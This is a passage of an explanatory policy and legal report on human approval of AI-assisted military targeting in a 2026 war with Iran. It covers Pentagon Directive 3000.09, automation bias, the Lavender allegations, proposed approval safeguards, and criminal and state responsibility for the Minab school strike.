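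## Does a human approval amount to human judgment?

The Pentagon usually responds to worries about AI in targeting by saying that a person always decides. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," Admiral Cooper said of the war with Iran in a March 2026 video, DefenseScoop reported. At a briefing on 16 April, he said that humans are "always in the loop", according to The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*. Task & Purpose notes that US military leaders have repeatedly given such assurances, while the extent of AI's role in strikes is still changing.

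No public account of the war appears to contradict Cooper by describing a strike that Maven ordered without an officer's approval. But Cooper's statement would be true whether an officer spent an hour with the target folder or glanced at one line on a list before approving a strike.

### What Directive 3000.09 covers

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's main rule on human judgment in the use of force. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, and the department last updated it in January 2023, according to a March primer by the Congressional Research Service (2026).

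The Department of Defense's current directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. An officer who switches on an automatic air defense system may have exercised enough judgment by deciding when and where to use it.

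The directive is more specific about the equipment. It requires tests in realistic conditions, controls that trained operators can readily understand, and data sources that the relevant staff can audit. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive this review when the military need is urgent.

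A semi-autonomous weapon, unlike an autonomous one, engages only targets that an operator has selected, but it may find possible targets, point them out and rank the selected ones. Much of what Maven does fits this description. However, the directive excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". Maven does not fire weapons, so the Pentagon can treat it as outside the directive.

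A lawyer could argue otherwise, because the Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system broadly enough to include the equipment a weapon needs to work. On that reading, Maven would be part of a semi-autonomous weapon system. It would still be exempt from the senior review, but it would have to meet the rules on testing, controls and data. Those rules matter most when a system makes recommendations. An officer who could easily audit the data on the school in Minab might have noticed how long ago it had last been reviewed.

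CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that people still read the directive as a rule about drones and munitions, but that it should also include the software that commands them. Its proposed definition covers any agent, including software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. That would apply to a future version of Maven that ordered strikes by itself, but not to Maven as commands say they now use it, because an officer still approves each attack. The House Armed Services Committee's defense bill for fiscal 2027 would go further by extending the directive to mission planning and target selection. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

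On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum giving the Pentagon 90 days to revise the directive and ordering annual reviews afterwards, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also puts the deadline in early September. The update was still pending in July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* called for tighter definitions. The department does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is presumably still in force.

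New targeting doctrine may deal with AI recommendations more directly. SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* says the doctrine warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight" but supplies no ethical guidelines. This account is secondhand. If it is accurate, each command has to decide what oversight means, because the warning comes without a procedure.

### What an approver needs

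*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. They were probably speaking to the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the House. Its hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists five witnesses, including representatives of Amnesty International USA and Human Rights Watch. Both groups campaign for limits on military AI, so their doubts are unsurprising. But the Pentagon accepts much the same premise for weapons, since its directive requires training and understandable controls as well as a person in charge.

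Suppose an officer has to approve a strike on the port warehouse whose outdated outline still includes a clinic. The officer needs time to open the folder, load a recent image and ask a question. Waiting for the answer may take longest, because the analyst who knows the site could be asleep or on another continent.

The officer also needs information that doesn't come from the record being checked. Maven might show a label reading "naval warehouse", a language model's summary describing a naval warehouse, and a low estimate of civilian harm. If all three derive from the 2012 record, they give the officer only one independent reason to approve.

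Human judgment also depends on whether the officer understands what the software is recommending. A target may rank near the top of the list because it is important or because a jet with the right bomb is close, and neither reflects how good the evidence is. An officer who mistakes the ranking for a measure of confidence will check the wrong targets.

Finally, the officer must be able to refuse in practice. If approval takes one click and refusal takes a written explanation and a call to an impatient general, tired people will approve. Refusing also carries more personal risk. If mines from the warehouse later sink a ship, everyone will know who refused, but if the bomb hits the clinic, the blame will be spread among the analysts, the lawyers, the database and the software.

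Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) finds that the bills before Congress do not specify how much time, information and independence an operator needs. The time needed probably varies by case. A radar track heading for a ship may need ten seconds of attention, while a building in a town may need an hour.

### A thousand targets in a day

US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). At that rate, a single officer approving every target without a break would have had about 86 seconds for each. Central Command surely used more than one person, but it has not published how many. The table shows how much the number of people matters.

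| Approvers | Hours each works | Targets | Time per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 1,000 | 86 seconds |
| 5 | 12 | 1,000 | 3.6 minutes |
| 20 | 12 | 1,000 | 14.4 minutes |
| 20 | 12 | 5,000 | 2.9 minutes |

The last row uses the daily number of targets that Manson says Maven can process. Fourteen minutes is enough to look at a recent image and read a summary, but probably not to get an answer from another agency. The table also assumes that the approvers do nothing else all day, which is unlikely in a headquarters at war.

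In a sworn declaration in June, the Pentagon's AI chief said that xAI's Grok had contributed to Maven workflows behind strikes on 2,000 targets within 96 hours, Just Security reports. If those were the first 96 hours, the pace fell after the first day. The remaining 1,000 targets would have taken three days, giving twenty approvers about 43 minutes for each.

Dividing 24 hours by 1,000 targets can mislead, though, because it measures only the last step, and staff develop most fixed targets long before a war. If the same twenty people had spent 30 eight-hour days on the targets beforehand, they would have had nearly five hours for each, and the approval on the day could reasonably be short. A commander may also approve a whole list with one signature, relying on the boards and lawyers who reviewed it earlier.

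But earlier work goes out of date. A week of analysis of the Minab base in 2013 would not have revealed a school that opened later. For a fixed site, it is more useful to know how recently someone checked its present use and how long they spent on it. Central Command has not published this information for any target in the war. The simple division is a better guide for targets that staff add during the fighting, since nobody has spent months on those.

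### How often people correct the machine

Even an officer with plenty of time to disagree with a machine's recommendation may not do so. Automation bias is the tendency to accept such a recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. Psychologists have studied it since the 1990s, mostly in aviation and medicine.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students fly a simulated aircraft, some of them with a computer that monitored the instruments and was usually right. When the computer failed to mention a problem, the students who had it noticed the problem 59 percent of the time, while students without a computer noticed 97 percent of the same problems. Both groups had the instruments in plain view, so those with the computer had apparently stopped watching them as closely.

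A more recent experiment comes closer to targeting. Colin Holbrook and colleagues, in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), showed more than 500 people brief aerial images and asked them to tell enemies from civilians. A robot then gave its opinion, which was in fact random, and the participants could change their answers before deciding whether to fire. When the robot disagreed, they usually changed their answers. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, the rate expected from guessing.

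The images appeared so briefly that many participants must have been unsure, and it is sensible to take advice when unsure. An officer who can reopen an image is in a better position. Still, the participants became much less accurate by following uninformative advice.

How much people rely on AI seems to depend on their experience with it. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to rely on it too much, and this bias leveled off among people who knew more. If the same holds for soldiers, a short course on operating Maven could leave staff with just enough knowledge to over-rely on it, so the course would also need to show them the system failing.

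None of these experiments tested trained targeting staff, who work in teams and know that a mistake can kill people. Some evidence from combat suggests that training doesn't remove the problem. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the Patriot's crews had been trained to trust its software. Those crews had seconds to respond to what looked like incoming missiles, so their case is better evidence about urgent targets than about less urgent ones such as warehouses.

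### Lavender and the 20-second check

The most detailed allegations about brief human checks in a war concern Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza. Yuval Abraham reported them in +972 Magazine in April 2024, and the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission included his article in its hearing record. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that it marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants early in the war.

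According to these officers, staff often spent about 20 seconds on a person before authorizing a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. They also said a sample check had found the system wrong in about 10 percent of cases. At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or about seventeen 12-hour shifts. If the error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the names would be wrong. Confirming that a target is male would catch cases where the software had marked a woman, but it would miss every man wrongly marked as a militant.

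The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether a person is a terrorist. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the definitions in international law and the military's own directives.

Part of this disagreement is about what to call the software. Both accounts of the checks can be true, because the military described what its rules require and the officers described what they did. Twenty seconds could count as an independent examination if nobody has set a minimum time. The officers' account is hard to test because they are anonymous, but they took part in the work, and the military has not published records that would refute them. In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), Human Rights Watch says it has documented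 Israel's use of automated digital tools in Gaza, some of which use AI.

Lavender is a poor proxy for Maven because it rated individual people, whereas most of the known US targets in Iran were military sites, and because the Israeli and US militaries have different rules. The allegations about Lavender are still relevant to Cooper's assurance, since an Israeli commander could have given the same assurance.

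### Mistakes people made by themselves

People have also made terrible targeting errors without any recommendation from a machine. On 3 October 2015 the crew of a US AC-130 gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The hospital was on the no-strike list. The military's investigation found that the crew had taken off without a full briefing. When the coordinates for their intended target pointed to an open field, they picked a large building nearby that seemed to match the target's description. They sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters before firing, but nobody there matched them to the no-strike list.

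A strong argument for tools like Maven is that software doesn't get tired and can compare a set of coordinates with every entry on a no-strike list in well under a second.

The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021 is a more awkward case for both sides. Drone operators watched a white Toyota for about eight hours before a missile killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an aid group. Staff had intelligence about an attacker in a white Toyota and interpreted Ahmadi's errands, including loading water containers, as preparations for a bombing. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, among other errors. The staff had more than thirty times the 14 minutes in the table above, but they used the time to collect evidence for what they already believed.

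These cases show that people using the software should be compared with people working without it, and that those without it don't always do better. Just Security reports that in early tests Maven correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell to 30 percent in snow. An analyst who deferred to that version would have done worse than one who ignored it. If a newer model got 95 percent right, deferring to it would help on average, though the analyst would stop catching the errors that only a person would notice. Global Security Review's *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) maintains that human judgment remained central to targeting in Iran. Without error rates for staff and software working together, it is hard to know how good that judgment was.

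### Better checks

Several changes to screens and procedures could make it more likely that an approval reflects human judgment. Most are inexpensive, but commands would have to accept delays to some strikes.

One proposal is to require a second source that AI did not produce. This would help catch a sentence invented in an AI summary, but it would not have helped much in Minab, because people had written the faulty record. The rule should instead require a source that does not depend on the record under review, such as a recent image of the building. Whether a person or a model first spotted the building in that image matters less.

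*To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, provides some experimental support for forced pauses. In the study, 199 people made choices about meals with help from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Some had to wait for the AI's suggestion, some had to ask for it, and some had to give their own answer first. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations of the AI's advice did, but participants liked them less. The third design would suit targeting, although choosing meals is a very different task. An analyst could look at the building and record what it seems to be before Maven reveals its label. A timer alone is weaker, because an officer can spend a 60-second pause looking at the same wrong label. Urgent defense against incoming missiles would need an exemption.

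Beside the approval button, Maven could also show the date when somebody last confirmed how the building is used, rather than the date of the latest satellite photo. Commanders at Minab reportedly bypassed warnings about old intelligence, so a date alone may not stop anyone. A stricter rule would make a named officer justify each strike on an unchecked building. But if half the targets on the list needed a justification, staff would soon type the same one every time, so the command would first need enough analysts to review most of the old records.

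Refusal rates are easy to track but can easily be misread. An officer who never refuses a target may be careless or may work with excellent analysts. Suppose 5 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong. An officer who approves all 1,000 will be right 99.5 percent of the time and may feel, with some justification, that checking is wasted effort. An officer who refuses five sound targets and approves the five wrong ones will have the same refusal rate as one who makes no mistakes.

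Airport screening machines insert pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags, and supervisors count how many the screeners catch. This also keeps screeners alert for something they almost never see. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner found in 2005 that people missed 7 percent of the objects they were searching for when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent did. A command could plant false targets in the same way during real operations, not just in exercises, and keep them strictly separate from the system that sends orders to weapons. It would then know what share of wrong targets its officers catch, and could slow down when that share fell.

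Commands can try this without waiting for Washington. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, has published five draft procedures for AI targeting at unit level because formal doctrine does not yet include any. Said's review of the Kabul strike also led to a recommendation that requires no software: assigning someone in the room to argue that the target is wrong. That person should have access to the original intelligence and the authority to halt the approval until someone answers the objection.

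## Who is legally responsible when an AI-assisted strike is wrong?

The United States is responsible for a wrongful strike by its forces, whichever office made the mistake. Convicting an individual is much harder because prosecutors must normally prove a guilty state of mind, and most people who help prepare a mistaken strike believe the target is military. AI software hasn't changed these rules, but it can make what each person knew harder to establish.

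### The state, the individual and the commander

A state is legally responsible for the acts of its armed forces and agencies. Victims in Minab would not have to show whether the DIA, Central Command or the Maven office was at fault, since all three belong to the US government. Kumar (2026), crisis advocacy director at Human Rights Watch, explains in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* that a government that violates the laws of war owes full reparation, including compensation.

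Reparation can be hard to collect because no international court can automatically hear the case. After the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Iran sued at the International Court of Justice. The United States settled in 1996 and paid $61.8 million for the families of the Iranian victims without admitting liability.

Individual criminal responsibility depends on what a person did and what they knew or intended. A commander who orders a crime is responsible on this basis, like anyone else. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are also liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them.

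A state can therefore break the law without any of its officers committing a crime. *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) examines whether the attack violated the law of war, and *The United States' Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) examines American accountability.

### The rules for an attack

The modern rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States, Israel and Iran are not parties to it, but the United States accepts many of its rules as customary law, which binds every state.

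Under the rule of distinction, forces may attack only fighters and military objectives. If an attacker is unsure whether an army is using a school, it must presume the school is civilian. Kumar notes that the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* has recognized a similar presumption since 2023.

The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. In the invented example of the port warehouse, destroying mines that threaten a fleet might justify some risk to people nearby, but destroying a few old crates would not justify killing a ward full of patients. The rule concerns expected harm, so a strike based on the 2012 outline could formally satisfy it because the staff did not expect any patients to be there. Just Security makes this point about Minab and raises the question of whether the estimate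 itself came from adequate precautions.

Precautions are therefore the most important of these duties for AI-assisted targeting. Those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including the time and staff available. The manual describes a duty of diligence, which poor military judgment alone does not violate.

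Just Security finds it hard to reconcile this standard with the use of years-old data on a fixed building whose conversion was visible in unclassified images. Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, adds in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* that planners had every opportunity during the long military build-up to choose the first day's targets carefully.

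What is feasible also depends on rank. A major with fourteen minutes for each target cannot hire more analysts, but a combatant commander can ask for them or shorten the target list. If a senior officer's choice caused the shortage of time, the shortage excuses the major more than the senior officer.

### Judging by what the commander knew

Courts judge a military decision on the information available when the commander made it. The leading case concerns General Lothar Rendulic, who commanded retreating German forces in northern Norway in late 1944. Fearing a Soviet pursuit that never came, he had the people of Finnmark province removed and their houses destroyed so that the enemy could not shelter there.

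In 1948, an American tribunal at Nuremberg accepted that, in hindsight, the destruction might well have been unnecessary. It acquitted Rendulic on this charge because, given how the situation appeared to him then, he could honestly have believed the destruction was urgently needed. The tribunal convicted him of other crimes, including the killing of hostages.

Later courts made the test more objective. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person would have expected after making reasonable use of the available information. An honest officer can fail this test by ignoring an obvious source. Rendulic was also guessing at an enemy's intentions, which he could not check, whereas an officer can often find out whether a building has become a school.

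Maven makes it harder to define "available" information. The officer cannot easily call a recent image of the warehouse unavailable if it is a few clicks away, so a platform that connects 179 data sources may raise the standard of care. But nobody can check 179 sources for every target, and a court would have to decide which ones a reasonable officer would check. For a fixed building in a town, those would surely include a recent image.

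It would also have to decide when an officer may reasonably trust the software. If the officer learned in training that Maven doesn't check the age of a record, trusting the label without looking further is hard to defend. If the Maven office wrongly told the officer that Maven does check, the mistake is much more reasonable, and more of the blame falls on that office.

### When does a mistake become a crime?

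The number of deaths does not settle whether an attack was a war crime. Corn (2024) points out in *The Conduct of Hostilities, Attack Effects, and Criminal Accountability* that war crimes in attacks are "almost always defined in terms of conduct". A deliberate attack on civilians can therefore be a crime even if the missile misses, and a strike that kills 150 people by mistake may not be one.

The table applies three bodies of law to an officer who approves the strike on the port.

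| What the officer knew | International Criminal Court | Yugoslavia tribunal | US military law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked properly and still had good reason to think the clinic was a warehouse | No crime | No crime | No crime |
| Never thought to check how old the record was (negligence) | No war crime | No war crime | Possibly dereliction of duty |
| Saw a warning that the record was old and approved anyway (recklessness) | Probably no war crime | Possibly a war crime | Dereliction, and conceivably manslaughter |
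| Knew the building was a clinic and aimed at it (intent) | War crime | War crime | Murder |

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, normally requires intent and knowledge, and the relevant crime is "intentionally directing attacks" against civilian objects. An officer who aims at what appears to be a barracks does not intend to hit a school. Neither the United States nor Iran is a party to the statute, so the court would need Iran to accept its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council to refer the case, and the United States could veto a referral.

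Kumar argues for a broader standard, under which recklessness is enough. The Yugoslavia tribunal said in its 2003 *Galić* judgment that a person who "recklessly attacks civilians acts willfully". Kumar also cites the tribunal's 1998 *Delalić* judgment and the Italian jurist Antonio Cassese, who would convict a person for shelling a town while taking a high and unjustifiable risk of killing civilians.

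These precedents offer limited guidance. *Delalić* was about the abuse of prisoners, which *Recklessness Intent and War Crimes* (2021) treats separately from targeting. A camp guard can see the victim, while an officer approving a strike may see only a label on a map. *Galić* did concern attacks, but the general's forces had shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo for almost two years, which is very different from a strike based on one wrong database entry. Still, the concept of recklessness is not limited to long campaigns, and Kumar acknowledges that experts disagree.

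Human Rights Watch defines recklessness as consciously disregarding "a substantial and unjustifiable risk". It then urges investigators to consider whether those responsible for the Minab attack should have known they were attacking a school. That is a weaker test, closer to negligence, because someone who should have thought of a risk but never did has not consciously disregarded it.

A long target list makes it harder to say what counts as a substantial risk. If each target on a list of 1,000 has a 0.5 percent chance of being wrong, the risk for any one target is small, but the chance of at least one mistake is over 99 percent. Every commander of a large campaign accepts some risk of this kind, so accepting it is not reckless on the numbers alone. It is harder to decide whether the commander was justified in taking the risk. The risk may have been justified if further checks would have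 taken weeks, but it probably was not if opening a recent image would have removed most of it.

### What a US court-martial could do

The Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law for US service members, has no list of war crimes, so prosecutors must charge ordinary offenses such as murder or manslaughter. Under the code, "willfully" generally means deliberately, so an international court's finding of recklessness would not automatically lead to an American conviction.

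The code punishes some unintended killings, including manslaughter through culpable negligence. But the killing must be unlawful, and an honest and reasonable mistake about the target would usually be a defense. Brian Cox, a retired military lawyer whom Kumar quotes, says that applying these offenses to targeting decisions is like forcing "a square peg through a round hole".

US officials have usually reserved the term "war crime" for intentional acts. After the 2015 attack on the hospital in Kunduz, the military found that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but concluded that they had committed no war crime, because they had not meant to hit a hospital.

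Just Security considers Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, on dereliction of duty, a more realistic basis for prosecution. The prosecutor must show that the accused had a duty, knew or reasonably should have known of it, and deliberately or negligently failed to perform it. The prosecutor does not have to prove that the accused intended to hit civilians. The maximum sentence for neglect that causes death is 18 months in prison, which some victims' families would consider too short for the harm done.

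Unlike Article 92, the federal War Crimes Act applies to civilians as well as service members, but it excludes collateral damage and lawful attacks. Its offenses of murder and mutilation do not fit an honest targeting mistake.

### Command responsibility

The modern doctrine of command responsibility began with the trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines near the end of the Second World War. His troops killed tens of thousands of civilians. The defense argued that American attacks had cut his communications and that he had not known of the killings. An American military commission convicted him in December 1945 of failing to control his troops, and the Supreme Court refused to intervene. Critics have said ever since that the commission punished him for his position rather than for any fault of his own.

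Later courts moved away from such a strict rule. In the *High Command* case of 1948, a tribunal at Nuremberg required some personal neglect by the commander. At the 1971 court-martial of Captain Ernest Medina, whose company had massacred hundreds of Vietnamese civilians at My Lai, the judge told the panel that Medina could be responsible for his men's crimes only if he actually knew what they were doing. The panel acquitted him. The Yugoslavia tribunal required less than actual knowledge. A commander could be responsible if he had information suggesting that subordinates might be committing crimes and did not look into it.

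The Rome Statute has separate tests for when military and civilian superiors are liable for their subordinates' crimes. A military commander is liable if he or she knew or should have known of the crimes. A civilian superior must have known of them or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them. Just Security applies a version of the civilian wording to US commanders and finds liability unlikely. A general would fall under the military test, which is easier for a prosecutor to meet.

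Even so, the doctrine may not apply to a mistaken strike, because it requires that someone under the commander committed a crime. If an analyst carelessly passes on the old warehouse record and an officer honestly approves the target, neither has committed a war crime. The combatant commander could then be prosecuted only for his or her own conduct.

If recklessness is enough for a war crime, an officer who approves a target after bypassing a warning may have committed one, and so may a commander who knew that officers were doing this and let it continue. If only intent counts, neither is likely to be guilty.

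The commander must also have had effective control over the person who committed the crime. A combatant commander can't discipline a DIA analyst in Washington or a Palantir engineer. In 2018 appeals judges at the International Criminal Court overturned the conviction of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose militia had committed murder and rape in a neighboring country. One of their reasons was that the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulties of commanding from a distance.

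### Is there a responsibility gap?

Philosophers have argued that some AI weapons would leave nobody to blame. Robert Sparrow made the best-known version of this argument in *Killer Robots* (2007). It concerns weapons that learn from experience and choose their own targets:

1. People may use a weapon in war only if someone can fairly take responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. An autonomous weapon may choose targets that neither its designers nor its commander could predict.
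3. The designers are not responsible for such a choice if they warned the military that it could happen.
4. The commander is not responsible, because the commander's orders did not determine the choice.
5. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.
6. No one can fairly take responsibility, so using the weapon is wrong.

The fourth premise is the weakest. A commander who releases a weapon knowing that it might attack surrendering soldiers has chosen to take that risk. Sparrow distinguishes this from firing artillery that sometimes misses, because a stray shell is an accident, whereas the autonomous weapon has chosen its target. That difference matters for deciding who chose the target, but less for deciding whether the commander knowingly put people in danger.

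The argument applies poorly to Maven. An officer approves each target, so the officer's decision determines what the missile hits. The second premise is still partly true, because nobody can predict every mistake in a language model's summary. But a misleading summary resembles bad advice from a human analyst, which armies have always had to deal with.

There is a gap in legal responsibility, though it has little to do with autonomy. If an officer makes an honest and reasonable mistake, perhaps no one is guilty of the resulting deaths. This was already true of strikes that staff planned with paper maps. AI could widen the gap by making mistakes look more reasonable, for example by placing an old label on a live map. Good logs from the AI tool could also narrow it by showing which warnings the officer saw.

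The opposite danger is that the human operator of an automated system takes the blame for a failure he or she had little control over. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone." A captain who approved 300 targets in a shift, using software that others chose and at a pace set by a general, could easily be blamed this way.

### Many hands and one commander

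In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called a related difficulty "the problem of many hands." So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. In the port example, the analyst's record was correct in 2012, and the DIA had thousands of other sites to review. The officer trusted the board, which had trusted the folder. Each person can offer a reasonable excuse, and criminal courts do not normally combine several people's small faults to convict one of them.

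Knowledge can be divided among people in the same way. In the Minab case, an analyst who took no part in the attack reportedly recorded in 2019 that the site had changed. No public evidence shows that this note reached the officers who approved the strike, so those who attacked may not have known about the change.

A common view is that the commander who approves a strike is always accountable for it. Just Security argues that the duty to verify a target "cannot be delegated to an algorithm" and that a human must remain accountable at the point of approval. This is right as a rule for running a military. The US Navy often removes captains whose ships run aground, even if they were asleep at the time, which gives every captain a strong reason to train the crew well.

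An officer can lose a command without being convicted of a crime, and it would be unjust to imprison one for a mistake that a careful person would also have made. Holding only the approver responsible would also be too lenient on the Maven office and the DIA. If an investigation always stops at the officer who clicked "approve", nobody else has much reason to fix the record or the software.

### Applying the law to each role

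| Role | Most realistic criminal charge | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Keeper of the database record | Dereliction, if a service member neglected a specific duty to update it | Many DIA staff are civilians, whom courts-martial cannot normally try |
| Targeting analyst | Dereliction, for passing on a record without a required check | Proving that the analyst had a duty to check and enough time |
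| Model builder | None for an honest error | The builder has no duty to verify a particular target |
| Maven program office | Dereliction, if a service member skipped a required test | The Pentagon may have waived the test |
| Approving officer | Dereliction, or a war crime if recklessness is enough | Proving what the officer knew |
| Combatant commander | The same charges for a personal decision, or command responsibility | Proving a subordinate's crime |

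Waivers of testing rules can reduce delay, but they can also remove legal responsibility for faulty software. Dereliction requires a duty, and the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board can waive testing rules that are not set by statute. If it waived a test that would have revealed a fault, an official in the software office who released the software without that test would have neglected no duty. The officials who granted the waiver would have used a power that the Secretary gave them.

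The model's developer is the least likely to face prosecution, because someone who trained a model to recognize buildings doesn't know which one a command will attack two years later. A developer who deliberately hid a dangerous fault would be more likely to face prosecution.

The approving officer faces the greatest legal risk, because that person makes the final decision and may have seen the warnings. Evidence against the combatant commander would more likely concern the system as a whole. A prosecutor would ask whether the commander knew that staff were bypassing alerts, and whether the commander had set a pace that made checking impossible. If both were true, the commander could be derelict even without having seen the file on the clinic.

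### How lawyers have judged the Minab strike

Legal analyses of the strike on the school differ more on whether it was criminal than on whether it was unlawful. The UN mission in the table is the Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran, which published its report on 17 September.

| Analysis (all 2026) | Did the strike violate the law of war? | Was it a war crime? |
|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch, March | Yes | Possibly, if those responsible acted deliberately or recklessly |
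| Boothby, March | It appears so | Only if the attackers intended to hit civilians or a civilian building |
| Just Security, March | Yes, particularly the duty to verify | Unlikely on the known facts |
| Kumar, April | Probably | Possibly, if those responsible were reckless |
| UN mission, September | Yes | Yes, on "reasonable grounds to believe" |

Kumar and Human Rights Watch should not count as two independent opinions, but others share their view. More than 100 US-based experts in international law, including Michael Schmitt and Harold Koh, signed a statement on 2 April saying that a violation was likely and that a war crime was possible if there was evidence of recklessness. In March, Amnesty International (2026) had also raised the possibility of a reckless, indiscriminate attack.

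The UN mission found that the United States had directed the strikes at the school "while being aware of a substantial risk" of hitting a civilian object, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes its conclusion that the United States "acted wilfully", by which the mission meant recklessly. President Trump's statement in June that "nobody did that on purpose", recalled in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (Lotz, 2026), denies intent but does not address recklessness.

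Some of the disagreement is about facts. The mission reported that the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The March analyses by Just Security, Boothby and Human Rights Watch do not mention this. If the mission is right, someone had probably looked at the site shortly before the attack, which would make the failure to notice a school harder to excuse. That would also be hard to reconcile with the account of an old record that nobody reviewed.

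The analyses also differ on the number of missiles. Just Security counted three strikes on the school compound, while the mission found two hits on the building, a short time apart. What happened between the strikes matters more than their number. If an officer saw children after the first explosion and could have stopped the next missile, letting it hit could be much worse than a mistake. If the military had programmed all the missiles in advance, the officer may have had no decision left to make. Just Security raised this question in March, and the Pentagon has not publicly answered it.

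Just Security doubted that commanders could be liable without evidence that someone had specifically warned them. New evidence has also weakened this argument. The database alerts that CNN reported in July were not specific warnings, but they are the best public evidence that somebody knew of the risk and went ahead.

Other disagreements are legal and would remain even if the Pentagon released every file. Boothby and Just Security say the war crime of attacking civilians requires intent, while the UN mission, Kumar and Human Rights Watch say recklessness is enough. Just Security also notes that the United States qualifies the rule of distinction so that a reasonable, good-faith mistake about a target does not violate it. Boothby adds that Iran appears to have broken its own duty by putting a school so close to a military compound. That would not release the attacker from the duty to verify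 the target.

The mission's choice of crime is also open to question. It accused the United States of "launching an indiscriminate attack", which usually means an attack not directed at a specific military objective. But the mission also found that the school was "the intended point of impact", according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). A missile aimed at one building that officers believed to be military is not obviously indiscriminate. The mission could reply that an attacker who fails to verify a target has not directed the attack at a military objective, but this stretches the usual meaning of "indiscriminate".

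The passages quoted in these reports also attribute recklessness to "the US". A state can be responsible for a violation, but a criminal conviction would require proof that a particular person knew of the risk. The mission had no American records because the United States did not answer its requests. "Reasonable grounds" is also a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt.

Two specialists who do not defend the war found the UN fact-finding mission's reasoning incomplete. *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026) rejects the mission's analysis, although it describes the whole war as an act of aggression and says US forces undoubtedly committed war crimes in it. In *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, Rona (2026) thinks the mission could have said more to make a convincing case.

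On the public evidence, the United States probably violated its duty to verify the target. The case for a war crime is plausible but unproven, and depends on who saw the alerts and what they understood. Trumbull (2026) warns in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* that this body of law is poorly suited to giving the public quick answers after civilians die. Dereliction is the charge most likely to succeed, but the military normally has five years to bring it. That period runs until February 2031 for the approval of the strike, but may already have ended for a failure to correct the record in 2019.

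## Who investigates a wrongful strike, and what does the public learn?

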